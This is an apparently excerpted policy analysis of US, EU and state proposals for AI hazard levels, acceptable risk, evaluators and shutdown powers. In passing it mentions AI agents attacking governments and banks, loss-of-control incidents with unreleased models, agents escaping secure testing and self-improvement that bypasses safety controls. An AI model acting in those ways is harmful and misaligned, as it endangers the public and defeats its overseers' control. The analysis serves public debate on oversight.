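Governments already set safety rules for nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines, and supporters of government-set levels ask why AI should be an exception. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* compares AI to cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a US agency, crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, analyses what happens to the dummies, publishes the data and sets national standards. The agency decides how safe a car has to be, even though carmakers know far more about their own cars.

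The comparison shows that a government can regulate a complicated product without building it. But Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares today's AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s and points out that flying became safe only after decades of new regulation and advances in technology. Safety evaluation relies on what people learned from past mistakes. If some AI accidents could be catastrophic, as the people who want strict levels believe, a regulator can't safely learn that way. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the precedents, but it doesn't strengthen the case for developers setting the levels, because they lack that experience too.

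### Adding up the risk from several developers

Governments can also do something that no single developer can, which is to limit the total risk. Suppose the public will tolerate a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that AI causes an accident killing at least 1,000 people. Five developers each adopt this figure as their own limit. If their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

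1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵ ≈ 5/10,000 = 1/2,000.

If five developers each run a risk of 1 in 10,000, the public faces five times the risk it agreed to, even though each company has stayed within a limit that sounds acceptable. To keep the total at 1 in 10,000, each developer would have to stay below about 1 in 50,000.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is very lax. The most permissive authority in the survey that Koessler and colleagues cite accepted only one in a million for an accident this deadly. Under the Dutch nuclear formula, 1,000 deaths is 10 × 100, so N = 100 and the limit is 10⁻⁵/100² = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

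Real accidents would probably not be independent, because one new jailbreak may work on several companies' models. If each company's individual risk stays the same, such shared weaknesses make it less likely that at least one accident happens in a given year, but more likely that several happen together.

A developer controls only its own share of the total risk. The five companies could negotiate shares among themselves, but a sixth company that allowed itself 1 in 10,000 would add as much risk as the other five together, and they would have no power over it. A government can impose a share on every developer in its jurisdiction, and can reduce each share to 1 in 60,000 when the sixth arrives. It would also have to decide whether equal shares are fair, since a company with hundreds of millions of users might argue that it needs a larger share than one with a few thousand.

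This is a good argument for having one body set the total, and only a body with legal power can bind a company that doesn't want to join. But nobody can currently test a model and show that its yearly risk is below 1 in 50,000, so the total is more useful as a guide to how strict the capability thresholds should be than as a limit an inspector could enforce. A US authority also couldn't assign shares to Chinese developers, so even a well-run national scheme would limit only part of the risk.

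### The coalition letter to the Senate

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders and members of the US Senate, which was then working on a framework for AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter. Its signatories form an unusually broad coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute. The individuals include Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.

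Above all, they want any framework to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory and enforceable safety standards. They also want independent evaluators to examine both the models and how companies develop them, and companies should not be able to refuse. Finally, they want federal rules to be a minimum, so that US states can add stricter ones.

The signatories base their case mainly on the companies' conduct. They complain that developers released products that endanger users and were not fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. They also write that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether a company is following best practice or even keeping its own commitments. The signatories welcome the companies' voluntary promises of transparency, but point out that the companies decide how much those promises cover.

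The letter sets minimum conditions and leaves the design of the standards to Congress. It doesn't propose hazard levels, choose an agency or specify how much risk is acceptable. Congress could therefore meet the main request with a binding standard so lax that no developer had to change anything. The signatories would presumably object, but they would need a further argument about how strict the standard should be.

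Two days before the letter, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that Senate negotiators were discussing. It would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to avoid harm (a duty of care), let the federal government block unsafe models, and override US states' AI laws. The draft would create much of the federal power the coalition wanted, but remove the state powers it wanted to keep.

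If the public should decide, it could do so through the federal government or the states. A single national scale would let people compare models and let a regulator limit the total risk across them, whereas separate scales in many US states could cause the same confusion as developers' own schemes. But if a weak national scale replaced a strict state one, that state's residents would lose protection their legislature had chosen. A federal minimum that allowed stricter state rules would avoid that loss, although developers would then have to follow several sets of rules.

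### A common hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned document from November 2026, is the fullest current proposal. It proposes a common hazard scale, federal examiners inside the companies, and legal consequences for defence contractors. The scale comes first because the other measures depend on it. Without an agreed scale, regulators have no basis for requirements, examiners have nothing to enforce, and courts find it harder to determine who is liable for an accident.

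Several agencies would write the levels together and decide which safeguards each level requires:

- the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the US government;
- the Department of Energy's national laboratories;
- the defence, intelligence and other national security agencies;
- the health agencies.

Each agency would contribute its own expertise and resources. Using so many makes sense because people who understand pathogens rarely also understand attacks on computer networks. However, a large group may be slow to agree, and the framework doesn't name an agency to settle disputes.

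The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It would fill a gap in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks, but it would omit harmful manipulation, for which Google DeepMind has a level. Automated AI research, which the three largest developers all include in their schemes, would count only if the agencies treated it as part of loss of control.

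The agencies would test the levels against real incidents. The framework doesn't describe a procedure, but the agencies could take an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face in July and check whether the scale would have put the model on a high level beforehand and, if so, whether the safeguards for that level would have stopped the attack. A scale that failed either test would need changing. There are few incidents to use, and none of them involved a biological weapon, so this method would test the cyber levels much better than the others.

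The agencies would have six months to publish the levels and a plan for implementing them. That is little time to cover three very different dangers, particularly since NIST's AI testing centre receives only $10 million a year. A first edition written so fast would almost certainly contain mistakes. Anthropic has needed at least nine versions of its policy in three years, even with direct access to its models. The short deadline would be easier to defend if the framework provided for regular revisions, but it doesn't.

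The document also leaves open how much risk is acceptable. Officials would have to answer that question, at least implicitly, each time they set the boundary between two levels. If the reason for having government set the levels instead of companies is the public's right to decide, Congress should probably give the agencies some guidance on acceptable risk or approve the levels they set.

#### Examiners inside the companies

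Under the framework, a team of federal examiners would work inside each company that develops the most advanced models. They would review safeguards while the company was still building a model and have full access to facilities and models. They would mainly test whether the safeguards match the model's risk and protect it against theft and misuse. They would deal only with national security and stay out of content moderation and business decisions.

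The framework cites federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants as its models. It also cites the Defense Contract Management Agency, whose staff work inside military contractors' plants and oversee manufacturing as it happens. An inspector who arrives after a weapon has misfired is too late, and an evaluator who first sees an AI model when it is ready for release could be too late as well.

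OpenAI's new embedded assessors show why the legal basis of access matters. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

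An examiner with a legal right of access wouldn't need the company's permission. But the framework provides access only to "facilities and models", and doesn't mention employees or internal messages. Von Arx thinks interviews are important because employees tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed. Congress would have to write access to employees and internal messages into the law, or a federal examiner could face some of the same obstacles.

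#### Consequences and precedents

Under the framework's part on defence AI, a model would need a documented risk assessment and independent testing before the military or intelligence agencies used it in a high-risk mission. Contractors would have to disclose known risks, the limits of their tests and significant incidents. This part also sets out the framework's penalties, under which companies that knowingly concealed serious risks, recklessly ignored warning signs or misrepresented a system's safety could be liable for the resulting harm.

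The framework is less definite about commercial models. Examiners would "identify and address" national security risks, but the document doesn't specify whether they could stop a release or would have to persuade somebody else to do it. A hazard scale without the power to stop a release would still let the public compare companies, but it would not by itself keep a dangerous model off the market.

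The document also overstates the strength of its precedents. It claims that for nuclear materials, pathogens and weapons, the US government defines the hazard and independent examiners verify the safeguards. But the biosafety levels are advisory and unevenly enforced, and the nuclear scheme relies partly on the government owning the facilities. The precedents show that public bodies can write hazard scales that experts use for decades, but enforcing such a scale for AI would need a new law.

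### Senator Cantwell's framework and rival proposals

Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework on 7 October 2026. Like the November proposal, it would have government write the standards, but it is clearer about what must happen before a release.

MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a framework in which NIST would write risk-based standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, with dangers including cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of human control, and agents that escape from secure testing environments. Government testers and independent experts would test models continuously. An independent auditor would have to verify that a covered model met the federal safeguards before its developer released it. Developers would have to give testers and auditors the access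 they need, disclose material risks and report serious incidents.

*Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that under the standards, safeguards would be proportionate to the risk, with closer review for systems that have dangerous capabilities or could improve themselves in ways that bypass safety controls. Cantwell also wants the standards updated regularly, which answers the objection that a law would lock in early mistakes.

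Democrats regained the Senate in November, winning 56 seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. That improved Cantwell's chances, since she could now return as chair of the committee, as MeriTalk had noted. A law would still need the House's agreement, and the president could veto it.

Other proposals would take parts of the decision away from companies. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) would use licensed independent evaluators and defines how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic. The definition covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer's activities will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

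That gives every developer the same measure of severity, but the word "material" leaves the acceptable likelihood open. The Dutch formula would allow an accident with 50 deaths a yearly chance of 10⁻⁵/5² = 4 × 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 2.5 million. A developer could consider a chance of 1 in 1,000 immaterial, while a regulator might set the limit several orders of magnitude lower. Somebody has to choose that limit, or choose capability thresholds that imply one.

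Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further. His bill would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and require companies to suspend work on advanced AI until regulators had set safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or could threaten humanity. Sanders plans to revive the bill in January.

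Whether companies must wait for the rules matters a great deal in practice. The November framework would give the agencies six months to write the levels, and it would not stop companies from continuing work in the meantime. Under Sanders's bill, a delay by regulators would delay the companies, so developers would want the standards quickly. The bill would also give officials great power over an industry before they had shown that they could write workable rules. His ban would need a usable definition too. TechRadar points out that computers have long exceeded people in some specialised tasks, so regulators would have to decide how broad a system's abilities must be before the ban applied.

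California may act before Congress does. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a panel of four experts that he had convened after AI agents attacked governments, banks and private companies. The panel wants the state to set standards for safety, security and transparency, drawing on national and international ones, and to require independent auditors to test models. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the panel also recommends letting state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut them down.

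This would give a public authority the power to stop a system, which the November framework lacks. Officials would use that power after a system had gone wrong, whereas Cantwell's audit comes before release. The panel also suggests that the state should be able to limit the use of AI to design AI. Newsom says California is filling a vacuum left by the federal government. Many of the largest developers are in the state, so its rules could affect models used everywhere, including by people who can't vote in California.

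### The line the US government already draws

The federal government already has a threshold of its own, for cyberattack. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and its text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process that works as follows:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and determine a threshold.
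2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, it becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
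4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

In the terms used for developers' schemes, this is a single capability threshold for one danger. Covered status gives the government and selected defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before more people can use the model. That period lasts at most 30 days and comes before release to partners, which may be well before release to the public. The order doesn't attach a list of safeguards to the threshold or limit how much risk a release may add.

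The arrangement is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would create an attractive target for attackers. The review may cover only top-tier products from US developers and exempt lower-cost software, according to a Politico report mentioned in Semafor's column.

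| | Executive Order 14409 | November framework | Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | NSA and other agencies, in secret | NIST, national laboratories, and security and health agencies | NIST |
| Dangers covered | Cyberattack | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control | Cyberattack, chemical and biological threats, loss of control, agents escaping tests |
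| Who checks | The government, if the developer agrees | Federal examiners inside the companies | Government testers and independent auditors |
| What can stop a release | Nothing in the order | Not specified | Failure to pass an independent audit |

#### A secret threshold

The voluntary framework was due by 1 August. Early that month, the White House said it had discussed a framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details, according to Semafor. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that officials had shared only high-level details with a handful of technology companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter asking the government to reveal how the reviews work. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the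 framework.

Secrecy has a purpose, because published cyber tests could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on them. Semafor's columnist thinks there is little to hide so far, because most knowledge of AI safety is in the private sector. In the columnist's view, the practical use of the process is to give the government an early look at new capabilities. If so, critics may be treating an intelligence-gathering arrangement as a safety standard.

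In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but objects to leaving the review to officials' discretion, without published thresholds, fixed timelines or accountability. She doubts that participation is entirely voluntary in practice, since companies probably judge that resisting would be worse for them than complying. The government had already used an export-control order in June to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days.

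De Mooy suggests a compromise modeled on export controls. For decades the US government has published thresholds, such as encryption key length or chip performance, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could look up whether the rules applied to their products. For AI, the government could publish a screen based on computation or particular abilities, such as automated cyberattack, and keep the detailed tests secret. A model that passed the public screen would go to the classified review.

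This would meet much of the objection without revealing the tests. The public screen would be less precise than a key length, because computation is only a rough guide to ability and each ability needs its own test. But the screen only has to determine which models officials examine, so some unnecessary reviews would be tolerable. Missing a dangerous model would be worse, and the government would need to keep lowering or redefining the screen as developers learned to get more from less computation.

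The secrecy also weakens the order as an example of public decision-making. Citizens can't judge whether a threshold is too lax if they don't know what it is. After the June shutdown, LawAI, a legal research institute, similarly called for addressing national security risks from AI in a transparent, legally sound and democratically legitimate way. It praised a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as the best attempt so far. De Mooy describes the draft as combining transparency requirements, independent audits and security testing. But LawAI opposed passing it as written, and wanted it to override fewer state laws and give federal authorities somewhat stronger powers.

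#### One agency as both author and judge

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the US science policy organisation Federation of American Scientists, criticises the order for giving the NSA's director authority over both the threshold and the decision on whether a particular model meets it. No outside body with the relevant expertise checks either decision, so an error in the benchmark could carry over into the result. The federation considers the choice of trusted partners similarly opaque, because the order contains no criteria for selecting them.

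To remedy this, the federation proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres, which do research for the government under long-term contracts. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by MITRE. The Department of Defense would designate qualified centres as third-party assessors, and government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation compares this to FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud computing services, in which outside assessors review a service before officials decide whether to authorise it.

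These centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Adding another assessor would take more time and money, but the federation considers this manageable because the centres already work for the Department of Defense.

That existing relationship is also the proposal's main weakness. The NSA is part of the same department, so the assessors would be independent of AI companies but dependent on the government for much of their work. They could still catch technical errors, particularly if they could record disagreement with the NSA in writing, but they would be less suited to challenging a threshold that the department wanted to keep high or low.

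The federation proposes that NIST consult the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions an organisation performs. A hospital system or a power company could then see what it must do to qualify for early access. Publishing these criteria would reveal nothing about the classified benchmark, so the government has little reason to keep them secret.

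## The case for dividing the decisions

Each side's argument is strongest for a different decision. People exposed to a danger have a strong claim to decide how much of it is acceptable, while developers are better placed to test a model and build its safeguards. Supporters of a division therefore want government to set the acceptable risk, or at least impose a legal duty, and developers to translate it into tests and levels. Evaluators independent of the developer would check the result.

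The US Department of Energy and its contractors share the work under the nuclear hazard categories, which shows that such a division can succeed for a long time. Most current laws and bills on advanced AI also divide the decisions, but they vary widely in how much they leave to the developer.

The translation from acceptable risk to a level is the hardest part to assign, because it looks technical and still decides how strict the scheme is. Suppose a law tolerates a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that a model leads to a biological attack. If n people a year try to use the model for one, and each succeeds with a small probability p, the yearly chance of an attack is about n × p. The developer therefore has to keep

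p ≤ 10⁻⁵/n.

A developer that expects 10 attempts a year can accept a success rate of one in a million, while one that expects 1,000 has to keep the rate below one in 100 million. Both meet the same public limit, but the second needs safeguards a hundred times as effective. An evaluator who only checks that the developer ran its tests properly would miss this difference, so dividing the decisions works only if someone outside the company also examines the assumptions.

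### The EU Code's risk tiers

The European Union combines a binding law with a voluntary code. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. A developer that doesn't sign the code must show by other means that it meets the law. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises compliance.

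Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer that has signed takes these steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks of its model. The list must include four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation.
2. For each of the four, it defines risk tiers in terms of what a model can do. It may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the current model has reached.
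3. It describes the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimates when it will have a model that goes past the highest tier reached so far.
4. It justifies the tiers, explaining why using them keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that fail.
5. It gives the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it.
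6. It tests each model against the tiers, normally with independent external evaluators as well as its own staff. If the risk isn't acceptable, it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market.
7. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, with its reasons for considering the risk acceptable, by the time of release. The Office can allow a short delay if it gets an interim report.

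The public authority has fixed the list of dangers and the form of the argument, but the developer still sets every threshold. The fixed list probably explains why manipulation, which OpenAI removed from its Preparedness Framework, came back in the document the company wrote for regulators. Because the Code contains no figure for acceptable risk, two developers could sign it and still set very different tiers for the same danger.

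If the AI Office disagrees with a tier, it can investigate and require the developer to act. The Commission's powers to enforce these duties, set out in Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, came into force on 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents and information. If those aren't enough to judge compliance, or if the Act's scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model through the developer's interface or source code and appoint outside experts to help. It can then open a structured dialogue with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. It can also require a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

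A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

However, the Office doesn't approve tiers in advance, and a release can go ahead while the Office is still reading the report. To challenge a lax tier, the Office has to argue, company by company, that the developer has failed in its legal duty to reduce systemic risk. A few successful challenges might eventually amount to a common standard. The powers are only four months old, so it is too early to know how readily the Office will use them.

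### The US state model

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and leaves still more to the developer. Its main duties fall on companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have revenues above $500 million a year. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests for them, addresses the risk and protects model weights. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

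Under SB 53, the developer chooses the thresholds, decides where a model stands and picks the safeguards. It can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess its risks and safeguards, but the law sets no minimum for their use and doesn't require an outside audit. The state learns about problems through reports of serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and through regular summaries of the risks from models that the developer uses internally. The law doesn't give the state the power to block a release.

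New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same pattern. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has enacted SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, finds that the three laws share transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Those shared elements don't include a public judgement on whether a developer's levels are strict enough. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

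*Trust but Verify* (2026) gives the fullest defence of this model. Ziosi wrote it with a large group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Policymakers who act early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies verify the companies' claims.

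SB 53 therefore serves as much to prepare for later rules as to set its own, and Ziosi and her co-authors write that it should not be the last step. Much of its effect depends on choices California still has to make, including how detailed a framework must be. A promise to restrict models that pose "serious risk" can't be enforced, because nobody can show that a company broke it, but a promise to restrict any model that lets half of a group of biology graduates complete a named laboratory task could be. The state also has to decide which companies the law should cover and how to sort the incident reports it receives. The report recommends that California strengthen the field of outside evaluators, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

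### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. Developers would still choose their own thresholds, but Congress would define acceptable risk, an agency would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and licensed evaluators would judge whether the largest developers' frameworks are good enough.

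The definition of acceptable risk is a comparison of costs and benefits. Safeguards are adequate if the anticipated benefits of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large both are. An evaluator who read this as a comparison of expected values would require

B > p × H,

where B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and H the harm it would do. Take a model with expected benefits of $10 billion a year and a possible catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The model would pass as long as the yearly probability stayed below 1 in 100. If the benefits doubled, so would the permitted probability.

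This is extremely lax by the standards of the nuclear industry. The authorities in the survey that Koessler and colleagues cite accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths. The comparison also leaves out who gains and who loses, so the profits from a model could justify a risk to people who never use it. An evaluator might read the definition more cautiously, and the agency could guide that reading. Still, the bill sets a public standard, which the state laws lack, and people can now debate it.

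The duties would grow with a developer's size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model. Companies with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a framework and a yearly audit. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenues and at least $10 billion in AI spending would need a licensed evaluator.

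The audit and the evaluation answer different questions. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework. The licensed evaluator assesses whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are adequate, including for models that only its staff use. The evaluation would run like this:

1. At least every six months, the evaluator sends a report to the developer and, at the same time, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The report lists weaknesses and recommends corrections.
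2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the evaluator what it has done or intends to do about them.
3. Within another seven days, the evaluator gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the first report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its response, with the evaluator's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If the evaluator found that a model falls short in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would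 have to justify the order. The developer could then go to court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

How much power this gives the Secretary depends on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, the power would cover any model that poses such a risk today, even if the harm might be years away. A court might follow the ordinary meaning and require harm that is about to happen. The sponsors should add a sentence to settle this, because the literal reading gives the Secretary much broader power.

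On the narrower reading, the bill has a large gap. If an evaluator finds a framework inadequate but doesn't find that a catastrophe is near, the bill doesn't directly require the developer to make the recommended corrections. The bill does require the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, which may close part of the gap. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the licensed-evaluator model, supports the bill but asks for more tools to make companies fix weaknesses early.

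The coverage thresholds have a simpler flaw. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, some of those models will fall outside the law, and Congress would have to amend it to cover them.

### Anthropic's draft bill

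Anthropic has circulated its own bill among members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, describes an early, private draft based on a framework that Anthropic published in June. The framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce.

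Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly. They would register with the department, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require them to get a licence by showing that their methods are adequate. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures but covers more dangers, including chemical and nuclear weapons and serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight.

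The two proposals differ more in procedure than in the list. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order and defend it afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington first, and no other agency could suspend a model. Requiring a judge protects developers from arbitrary or political orders, which is a concern when the same government shut down Anthropic's models for nineteen days in June. It also means that a dangerous model stays in use during the litigation unless the court acts very fast. Anthropic would benefit directly from this protection, which affects how much weight its draft deserves.

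CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other leading developers had, but was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. That seems right. The draft has a public definition of catastrophe but apparently no public test of whether a developer's ordinary safeguards are adequate, so it leaves more of the first three decisions with companies.

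### The Senate talks

Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) tried to agree on their own bill. The draft's duty of care would have let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). If the government had blocked a model, its developer could have challenged the decision in federal court.

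A duty of care is the loosest way of dividing the decisions. The government states a general obligation, each developer works out what that obligation requires, and officials or judges decide later whether the developer did enough. Developers would still be free to change their methods, but they couldn't be sure in advance which levels would satisfy a court.

The senators disagreed over who should run the tests. Stan reported in September that Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test models. The senators had published no text by the middle of that month, and by the end of it the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Cruz as saying that any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the election.

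### Since the November election

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte still hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in the full House in December. By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, expand the reporting of safety incidents, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

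The first change has the most effect on who decides. The July text would stop US states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and its sponsors had the California, New York and Illinois laws in mind. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Under the new version, a state could keep or adopt stricter levels. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

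His support may be hard to replace. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats will have 56 seats, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* says Congress is now much less likely to override state laws, but that gridlock is a real possibility. A bill that most Democrats prefer could therefore lose the votes it needs, leaving the state laws as the only binding American rules.

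The current Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Cruz, who will lose his position as committee chair, told reporters he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk next year. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* also reports that John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator, wants robust requirements for third-party evaluation.

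As they stand in December 2026, the schemes assign the four decisions as follows. The table includes the two pure cases for comparison.

| Scheme | Defining levels and acceptable risk | Placing a model on a level | Fixing safeguards | Checking and stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely developer-set | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| EU AI Act and Code | Code lists four dangers; developer defines and justifies tiers | Developer, normally with outside evaluators | Developer | AI Office, which can restrict or recall a model |
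| California's SB 53 | Developer, in a published framework | Developer | Developer | State enforces the framework but can't block a release |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Congress defines acceptable risk; Commerce sets minimum requirements for frameworks; developer sets thresholds | Developer; licensed evaluator reviews the largest companies | Developer; evaluator recommends corrections | Auditors and evaluators check; Commerce can suspend a model |
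| Anthropic's draft | Congress defines the harm that justifies a halt; developer writes its safety plan | Developer; registered evaluator reviews | Developer | Evaluators check; a judge can halt a model at Commerce's request |
| Senate talks (stalled) | Congress sets a duty of care | Disputed | Developer, by reasonable steps | Government can block a model, subject to court challenge |
| Purely government-set | Public authority | Public authority | Public authority | Public authority |

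### Complying with a weak framework

A company could comply fully with SB 53 and protect nobody. Its framework might require extra safeguards only for a model that can design, build and release a new pathogen without human help. The company could publish this threshold, test every model against it, and truthfully report that none has crossed it, while its models give novices a great deal of help with known pathogens. The attorney general would have no broken promise to punish, and an auditor who checked compliance would report no violations.

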